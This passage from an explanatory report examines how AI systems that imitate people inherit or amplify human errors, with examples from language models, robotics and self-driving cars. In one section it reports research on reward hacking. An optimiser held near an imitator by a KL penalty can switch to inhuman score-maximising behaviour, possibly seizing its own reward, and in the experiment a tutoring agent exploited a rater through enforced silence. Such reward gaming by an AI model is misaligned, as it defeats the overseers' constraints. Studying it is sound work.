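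Discussion doesn't reliably correct a mistaken majority either. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups of AI agents that started out mostly wrong settled on a wrong consensus. On questions where a correct minority could have changed the outcome, the majority overruled it at least 71% of the time, and increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference.

The right answer is often available, then, but the system needs a way to recognise it other than counting votes. Overruling the majority can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these "regressions" separately from "rescues", in which a right answer replaces a wrong one. On competition mathematics, a second model's answers could improve on a weaker model's majority vote, but the tests did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

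### Human misconceptions in language models

The classic evidence that shared human errors survive copying is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper calls a model's answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is false but has a high probability in the model's training text. The best model, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the errors.

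Larger models generally did worse. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave an unhelpful answer about mirrors reflecting light. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. On similar questions without a misconception, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. This suggests that they had learned human text more accurately, including its superstitions. The 58% understates how truthful GPT-3 was in general, because the researchers discarded many questions that it consistently answered correctly. But larger models also did worse in another model family, which wasn't used to choose the questions.

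These models did little except imitate text. Developers now train models much further, and the results on human biases are mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 business decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. Like people, the models showed strong anchoring, meaning that an irrelevant number pulled their estimates towards it. On four of the other five biases, they leaned in the opposite direction to people, though the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same facts as a gain or a loss. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's overall bias. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five items that tested it. That is encouraging, but five items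 are too few to settle the matter.

In other tests, AI largely avoids the human error. People often judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a result in which people made this mistake in 58.5% of judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%. If people err at about the same rate on every question, a system that reproduced the full range of human answers in proportion would also have erred 58.5% of the time, and one that always gave the most common answer would have been wrong nearly every time. GPT-5's rate fits neither pattern, so it is clearly not just copying people on this task.

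A model that can identify a bias may still reproduce it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, with two invented currencies of equal value. They told the models that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other, which shows only that people like having more money. The models still came to prefer the currency people had chosen. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the human bias in the summary, the stronger the bias in the models' own choices, even though the research described it as a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the summary, so this result may partly reflect their following that instruction rather than imitating people.

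Software gives more direct evidence of copying, because researchers can compare a model's mistake with the original character by character. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, all now old, on completing code where programmers had once introduced bugs. The models wrote correct and faulty code about equally often, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the historical ones. The link to human behaviour is harder to establish for psychological biases, because, as *CogBias* (2026) cautions, a model can show the same pattern of errors as people from a different cause.

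Human bias also does not always carry over in the same direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that the direction depends on where the bias enters the data. Suppose that loan officers demand more of applicants from one group. A system trained to copy the officers' decisions will apply the same higher standard to that group. But a system trained on repayments will have data only on the group's strongest applicants, who repay unusually well, so it may come to favour the group.

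### The same error in every copy

When one policy replaces thousands of people, the pattern of errors changes even if the average error rate does not.

Suppose 1,000 drivers meet an unusual road layout and each has an independent 20% chance of misreading it. The number who misread it will average 200 and will nearly always be between 160 and 240. Now suppose a single policy drives all 1,000 cars, and there is a 20% chance that it has learned the wrong reading. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

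If each error does a fixed amount of harm, the single policy and the independent drivers do the same expected harm. The single policy does more if errors make one another worse, as when stalled cars block roads that other cars need. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, for example, it does about five times as much. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) applies this kind of model to farming. When many farms follow the same recommendation system, an error in it leads them all to apply too much fertiliser or all to apply too little, and the cost rises with the square of the total imbalance.

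*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it but still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the danger (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). The paper is mainly about hiring, where a common fear is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.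 This is a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't apply to accidents, because the number of crashes isn't fixed.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a single algorithm loses the information that varied judgements would provide. It loses the benefit of averaging them, and it tends to favour familiar options over uncertain ones that might turn out better. They reply that a single algorithm could combine many different ones and do at least as well as they do separately, though they are unsure whether this is practical. The loss is severe for shared errors. While 30% of people still act correctly, anyone can compare their results with the majority's. Once every copy takes the most common action, there are no new results of that kind to show that the action is a mistake.

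However, people can correct a single policy everywhere at once, which they can't do with the seven in ten drivers who roll through a stop sign. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove with one algorithm, because every outcome can be traced to the same source.

A recall by the robotaxi company Waymo shows how such a correction works, although the fault did not come from copying people. Waymo's software sometimes prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, police issued 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November 2025. Waymo updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November, faster than any campaign could retrain human drivers.

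But an update that reaches every car may not fix the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, is investigating further incidents there from January 2026. A fleet operator can at least restrict its cars until a repair is ready. NHTSA (2026) records that some Waymo cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on all 3,791 affected vehicles while it was still developing a remedy.

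Correction also depends on someone noticing the error. When a self-driving car is cited by police for passing a school bus, the company learns of the error from outside the system. A shared human error often produces no such signal, because the people who review the system's actions would mostly have done the same thing. Checking with other models has the same weakness. *LLMs as a Jury* describes a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those cases. A company can update its whole fleet overnight, but it will have no reason to if its only check is whether the cars drive as people do.

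## Where the machine differs from the people it copies

Copying can do harm even when the people in the recordings act well, because the machine may lack their abilities, respond to different cues, or reach situations the recordings don't cover.

### When the closest copy is the worst one

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the reference website Arbital. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of attempts the person succeeds in about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the person does.

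By several natural measures, the robot that best imitates this person fails every time. One measure is the chance that robot and person do the same thing in a given trial. The robot can't succeed in three seconds, so the two match only when both fail, which happens in 5% of trials if the robot always fails and 2.5% if it fails half the time. KL divergence gives the same result. The person has zero probability of succeeding slowly, so a robot that ever does so has infinite divergence, while one that always fails has a divergence of about 3.0.

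Christiano also mentions how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, and the case is a little weaker by that measure. Suppose a judge sees one trial, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and guesses whose it was. The best judge is right 97.5% of the time against any robot that fails in at least 5% of trials, so a robot that always fails is no harder to identify than one that fails 5% of the time. Constant failure is the hardest behaviour to identify only if the judge's score also depends on how confident each guess was.

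The useful behaviour is to stack the blocks slowly, which this person never does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has no permitted policy here, because it may fail at most 50% of the time, it can't succeed quickly, and the rule forbids it to succeed slowly.

An engineer could avoid this problem by having the person stack the blocks by remote control, using the robot's own arm. Every recorded action would then be one that the robot can perform. Christiano considers this set-up but expects that most realistic systems will still be unable to match people exactly in any rich domain. Such a system's behaviour depends on how its designers measure closeness to human behaviour. Christiano's fallback is to maximise a score, either for the outcome or for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, which brings back the risk of a flawed proxy.

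Some learners also can't represent the range of things that people do. Suppose half of the demonstrators pick up a cup by its handle and half by its rim. A system trained to output the single position with the lowest average squared error will reach for a point in between and may miss both. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a test on an insertion task with one millimetre of tolerance. A method that can represent several distinct actions succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ordinary regression.

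Copying a person exactly can be impossible even when the task is trivial. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes a case with infinitely many questions in which every answer is correct. A system needs no training to answer correctly, but no number of examples would let it reproduce one demonstrator's choice of answers. How closely a system copies a person is therefore a poor guide to how well it does the task.

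### Cues that people do not use

A machine that imitates people can match their recorded actions for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the network that receives the dashboard images learns to brake only when the light is on, and it drives badly.

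The mistake is hard to avoid because the light predicts braking very well. If a driver brakes for four seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light is already on in about 39 of the 40 pictures. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets only the first picture wrong. But a car that follows this rule on the road never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

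A network that copies people can pick up a wrong cue when it has more information than it needs, or when the recordings lack something that people relied on. If drivers brake for pedestrians whom the camera can't see, the network has to connect the braking with something else in the picture. The way people arrange a demonstration can also mislead it. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails if someone moves the bowl.

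De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in five simulated tasks, including a car climbing a hill and three Atari games. They added the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input, a cue much like the brake light. All the networks predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. But those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

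They found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. Yet it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. This comparison isolates the cause less cleanly than the five tests do, and the collision counts varied widely. Still, judging the networks by their resemblance to recorded drivers would have meant picking the worse driver.

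To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any subset of its inputs. They then compared the subsets, either by letting the network act and measuring how well it did, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. Letting the network act worked within tens of attempts in the two simplest tasks. Expert advice helped in those tasks but not in the Atari games. Both methods needed information beyond the recordings. Reliance on the wrong cues, which researchers call *causal confusion*, remains common, and *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce it by also recording where people look as they act.

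### Small errors that build up

Even a copy that uses the right cues makes occasional errors, and each error changes the situation the copy faces next. A self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches a position that good drivers are seldom in, so its training data contains few examples of how to get back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert encounters. The copy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most:

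T²ε

The chance that the copy leaves the expert's path at some point is at most *T*ε. In the worst case it never returns, and each of up to *T* remaining steps adds the maximum penalty of 1. Multiplying the two gives the bound, which quadruples when the task doubles in length. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the extra penalty can reach 10, whereas it would be 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

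The standard remedy came later the same year from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who also note that some tasks really do show this quadratic growth. In their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), engineers train a copy on expert recordings and let it act. They then ask the expert what to do in each situation that the copy reached, add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat. The aim is a low error rate in the situations that the copy itself gets into. If that rate is ε, the extra cost is at most:

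uTε

*u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. But if a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert to show what to do in the situations that the copy's mistakes lead to. De Haan and colleagues point out that engineers may be unable to put a human driver into dangerous situations.

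Researchers have since found that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that longer tasks need not require more recordings if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, and the total reward at stake stays the same. Roughly, a longer task gives the copy more chances to err, but each recording of it also contains more examples to learn from.

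That result compares the copy with the expert's recorded behavior, including slips. Sriraman and colleagues asked how much data a copy needs to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If it learns only from recordings, the amount can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Longer recordings are much less likely to be free of slips, which helps explain this growth. If an expert slips on 5% of steps, about 6 in 1,000 recordings of a 100-step task contain no slip, compared with about 4 in 100,000 for a 200-step task. Asking the expert about situations that the copy reaches avoids the exponential growth. In experiments with arithmetic problems and a noisy expert, this approach did much better than learning from recordings.

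In the theoretical worst case, copying errors grow even faster for robots, whose movements vary continuously. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that an error can double at every step, even in a smooth and predictable world, so that after 20 steps it has grown by a factor of about a million. *Action chunking*, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time, slows this growth. With five actions at a time, the factor is about 1,300. A robot that chooses each action from slightly outdated observations gets the same benefit. However, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the total error may grow only in proportion to the length of the task if the physical system damps small disturbances and the policy responds to them gradually.

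Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether robots' tasks damp disturbances by nudging single actions in twelve simulated tasks and tracking whether the effect grew or shrank. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. Letting the policy reconsider after every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The growth was slow, however, and in three of the tasks with human demonstrations, the median rates imply that an error becomes 1.2 to 1.5 times as large over 24 steps. Goyal concludes that engineers should train robots explicitly to recover from errors rather than expect ordinary imitation to teach this.

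*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that accumulating errors had a large effect on performance only when the robot had learned from as few as 100 demonstrations. This is encouraging for routine work, where recordings are plentiful, but less so for emergencies, which are rare even in very large collections of recordings.

### Situations with no precedent

In a situation unlike any in its data, a careful imitator can't be sure what a person would do, so it has to give some probability to many actions, including some that no person would take. A system that samples from the imitator will seldom take a very strange action, but an optimiser that only has to stay close to the imitator can seek out whichever strange actions score highest. Cohen and colleagues proved in a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that a KL penalty, which penalises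 divergence from the imitator, may do little to prevent this.

The imitator differs from people partly because training penalises it heavily for giving a very low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence measured in training is only about 0.01. An optimiser that matches the imitator exactly will also take the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite.

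The main argument concerns an idealised imitator that gives a starting weight to every computer program that could be generating the person's actions. The weight halves with each extra bit of program length. As data comes in, the imitator shifts weight towards the programs that predict well, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

Any program that predicts people well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some simple, unprecedented event, such as the date reaching 1 January 2040, and from then on predicts whatever actions would maximise the optimiser's score. The variant is longer only by the code needed to recognise the date and maximise the score. Because the two programs make the same predictions until 2040, no amount of data from before then can favour the original. If the extra code took 30 bits, each variant would keep about a billionth of its original's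 weight, so the imitator would have to give a probability of at least about one in a billion to people becoming score-maximisers on that date. Real code would be longer and the probability lower, but the reasoning is the same.

A system that samples from the imitator can ignore odds of one in a billion, but for an optimiser under a KL penalty, those odds keep the penalty for switching small. Before the event, the optimiser can act exactly as the imitator would and incur no penalty. Adopting the score-maximising behaviour then produces a divergence of at most ln(2³⁰), or about 21, however long the behaviour lasts. The careful ten-step correction described earlier produces a divergence of about 30, so the penalty could deter the correction more strongly than a permanent switch to inhuman behaviour.

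The theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove is general. After any unprecedented event, there is a policy that achieves almost the highest possible score and whose total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the system's life, stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how short a program can recognise the event, compute the score and specify the level of performance to reach. It does not depend on how long the system runs or how safely the people in the data behaved. If near-maximal scores require the system to take control of its own reward, as the researchers think plausible, a designer would have to set a tight limit on total divergence to prevent it. (A quantilizer that ranked whole plans would be less exposed. With *q* = 0.1, it could raise odds of one in a billion only to one in 100 million.)

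More data makes new events harder to describe, which makes the variant programs longer and the penalty for switching larger, but this happens too slowly to help much. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. "The trillionth step" is a simple event, and so is "step 10 to the power of 100", so a system that has run for a very long time still has easily described milestones ahead. The researchers see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

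They also looked for the effect in a real language model. The imitator was the base version of Mixtral, trained only to predict text. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. An automatic rater scored how positive each reply was, and the agent was rewarded according to that score. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. They had first tried the usual penalty on each word, but once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a stronger one stopped it from learning at all.

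The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty turn from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the rater scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With a divergence budget of 20, the agent used much of it early to establish this silence, and continuing the silence used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10, it could not enforce silence completely, but it used nearly all of the budget trying. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared the transcripts and rated the untrained imitator's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time and better than the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time.

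With a budget of 10, an agent can consistently do what the imitator does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the imitator overestimated how often people behave this way, and the agent exploited the overestimate. Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total budget halved the average divergence per word but did not make the agent more human. The agent was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10, and more often with a budget of 20. A designer who tracks only the average per word could therefore miss the change in behavior.

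The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a real imitator gives too much probability to a simple, inhuman behaviour and that an optimiser can exploit this with little penalty. It does not show that near-optimal behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run and that today's language models only loosely resemble. A silent teacher is a bad outcome but not a catastrophic one, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they tested were too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when unsure. This would restore the protection in theory, but they leave open how to build a practical version.

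## Driving: human errors that a copying system keeps

### The rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla released software that deliberately let cars pass through all-way stops, junctions where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The update went to a small group of drivers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

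Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to be met for the car to pass a stop sign without stopping completely. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. It had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility on the approach had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

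Tesla let its software roll through stop signs at junctions that appeared empty, where people are also most likely to do it. The software was more consistent than human drivers because it rolled through every time Tesla's conditions were met.

Tesla met the US regulator, NHTSA, twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. It switched the feature off with an update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. The reason given for the recall in NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) is that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Neither document compares the software with human drivers, who roll through the same junctions every day. The seven conditions didn't remove the risk, because they depended on what the car detected, and a car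 that doesn't fully stop has less time to notice a cyclist it missed on the approach.

Tesla designed the feature, set its conditions and gave drivers a switch for it, so the recall is evidence that a company deliberately allowed a human-typical action, not that imitation learning picks up bad habits.

European regulators now face a similar choice about speeding. *自动驾驶可以超速？* (周, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, describes an FSD setting that lets drivers choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Sweden's transport administration opposes EU-wide approval of FSD unless Tesla removes this ability. The agency argues that letting automated systems break the limit systematically could weaken the law and reduce the safety benefit of automation. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects on legal grounds in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches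 UN and EU rules* (2026).

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD can exceed the speed limit in Europe. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest permitted speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. EU countries may vote on approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Violations by the later software

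Later versions of FSD rely on neural networks that Tesla trains largely on recordings of human driving, so the system could now learn a bad habit without anyone writing a rule for it. American regulators are investigating traffic violations by these versions, but they have not established that copying human drivers is the cause.

The main inquiry began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports describe cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane for oncoming traffic. In at least some incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely at a red light and then driven on while it was still red, which looks unlike any common human habit. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland,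 which suggests the software misread that junction. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

By December 2025, NHTSA had received 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for parts of its answer because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Electrek reported in 2026 that the inquiry was one of three concurrent federal investigations into FSD.

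A newer allegation, that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, is closer to an ordinary human failing. It comes from a petition recorded in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The evidence is three videos, and none of the reported incidents involved a crash. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that the agency has not decided whether to open a full investigation.

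A robotaxi might speed past a school because the drivers in its training data did, or because it failed to read the sign. Video of the car can't show which explanation is right. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey with the same uncertainty, where Tesla's data confirm only that some form of driver assistance was on. To show that a car had copied a habit, investigators would need to compare its behaviour with the recordings it learned from.

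### Learning from drivers who react late

When a supervised car starts to do something wrong, the driver takes over and the car records what happens. One way to improve the car is to train it to copy these recordings, but Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving While Deployed* that drivers often take over too late, so a car that copies them may learn to react late too. Drivers also take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and copying them then teaches the car to abandon a good manoeuvre.

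Supervisors probably share the error of reacting too late. A driver can brake on seeing a hazard, but a supervisor must also realise that the car is not going to brake.

Ren and colleagues worked with a driving model installed in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Ten times a second, the model proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the start of the one it ranks highest. Each time a driver took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers, mostly related to navigation, lane changes and avoiding obstacles.

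The researchers first assembled alternatives to the path each car took. Five were the driver's own correction, moved earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Moving a correction earlier can send the car off the road, because a turn that suits one point on a bend may not suit an earlier one. The researchers therefore added the model's own 32 paths and three random variations of each.

A second network then learned to score the paths. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learned to give higher scores to paths close to the recorded one. In the six seconds before a takeover, it gave this closeness much less weight and learned to score the recorded path below the alternatives, because that path had led to the takeover. It learned this without anyone labeling the correct alternative by hand.

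Finally, the researchers retrained the part of the driving model that plans its path. When an alternative path in those six seconds beat the recorded one by a clear margin, the model learned from the alternative. This replaced about a third of the training targets in that period, and the model copied the recordings everywhere else.

They tested the results in a simulator, using scenes rebuilt from takeovers kept out of training. A run succeeded if the model produced a valid path and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb.

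| Situation | Scenes | Deployed model | Copying the takeovers | Improved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
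| All scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying the takeovers helped overall, so the drivers' corrections were useful even when they came late. Copying did worse than the deployed model in two situations, but only by five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49, which could easily be chance. Training on the improved targets led to success in 37 more scenes than copying did, with the same recordings and amount of training, which is stronger evidence that copying preserves human error.

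In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed model braked too gently and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder, slowing almost to a stop. Braking for a pedestrian is human-typical, and the improvement came from doing it sooner.

Departing from the recordings more freely worked less well. Replacing the recorded path whenever any alternative scored higher changed 78% of the targets and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. When the researchers trained the model directly to maximise the second network's score, it succeeded in only 77.3% of scenes. Proxies often become less reliable under strong optimisation, and the researchers suggest that this happened here because the training led the model towards paths unlike those the scoring network had learned from.

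The test was limited because the other vehicles followed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. All of the scenes also came from moments when a driver had taken over, so the success rates don't describe ordinary driving.

### Imitation compared with safety-based training

Engineers can also score paths by explicit safety rules. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of one network on different signals and tested them on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes. NAVSIM gives a combined score out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time gap, making progress and driving smoothly. The version trained on imitation alone scored 82.5, the one trained on safety rules alone scored 87.2, and the one trained on both scored 88.8.

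A further stage of training raised the score to 90.0. For each scene, the network proposed 1,024 paths and learned to prefer the best of them to an unsafe one that closely resembled the human driver's. This was meant to teach it that human-like paths can be dangerous.

The comparison somewhat favours the safety rules, because the network trained on them learned from the same score that the benchmark uses. Even so, the network trained on rules alone scored lower than imitation at avoiding at-fault collisions (95.3 against 97.6). It drove more aggressively, making more progress but leaving smaller safety margins. The human examples evidently contained some caution that the rules lacked.

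The human drivers scored 94.8, higher than any version of the network. Most of the imitator's shortfall therefore came from copying people inaccurately. Ordinary imitation training penalises a path by its distance from the human one, so stopping a metre too late gets the same penalty as stopping a metre too early, even though only stopping too late could mean hitting the car in front.

Some of the human drivers in the NAVSIM recordings set bad examples. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, found one who drove on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another who turned left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. They built a network that adjusts a given path, and trained it by trial and error with a simulated score for safety, progress and comfort. Adjusting the human paths raised their average score on a newer version of the benchmark from 90.3 to 91.9 across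 all test scenes. In the scenes where people had scored below 80, the average rose from 50.0 to 60.8.

The larger gain comes partly from selecting the worst human driving, which leaves the most room for improvement. In those scenes, compliance with traffic lights rose from 70.4% to 77.5%, so more than a fifth of the adjusted paths still broke the rule. One measure of comfort also got worse. The results still show that a system can start from human driving without keeping all of the human mistakes.

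### How safe is the human baseline?

The more often people crash, the more a system loses by copying them. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places.

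The raw reports were not comparable because people leave around half of all crashes unreported, whereas self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or occurred when the automation was off. This left 736 crashes across all companies.

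Next, they judged which of these crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 qualified. Waymo had 89 of the qualifying crashes, and in 64 of those the car was driving without a human supervisor.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 such crashes. They had only 64, a count small enough that chance alone gives the reduction an uncertainty range of roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgements add uncertainty, but to erase the difference, they would have had to leave out more than twice as many crashes as they counted. The results for individual cities are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it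 had driven relatively little.

Fatal crashes are too rare to support a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports several researchers' doubts about the safety evidence. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average one death per about 80 million miles, so Waymo's raw rate is higher.

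Raifman agrees that this doesn't settle the question. At the average human rate, a fleet would average 1.6 deaths over that distance and would have two or more nearly half of the time. A fleet that was 68% safer would still have two or more about 9% of the time. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison needs around two billion miles. Waymo's director of safety research accepts that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

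Other objections concern whether the comparison is fair. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and that frequent software updates mean the record combines results from several versions of the driving software. Koopman adds that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly provides the independent analysis Liu called for, but it relies on mileage Waymo chose to release. Its data also end before Waymo made its cars drive more assertively and before the company's 2026 recalls.

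The study gives good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the places where Waymo operated. It doesn't show which differences in behaviour were responsible. The human crash rate includes drivers who were drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones, and much of the gap could exist because the cars never have these lapses.

### Copying an ideal driver

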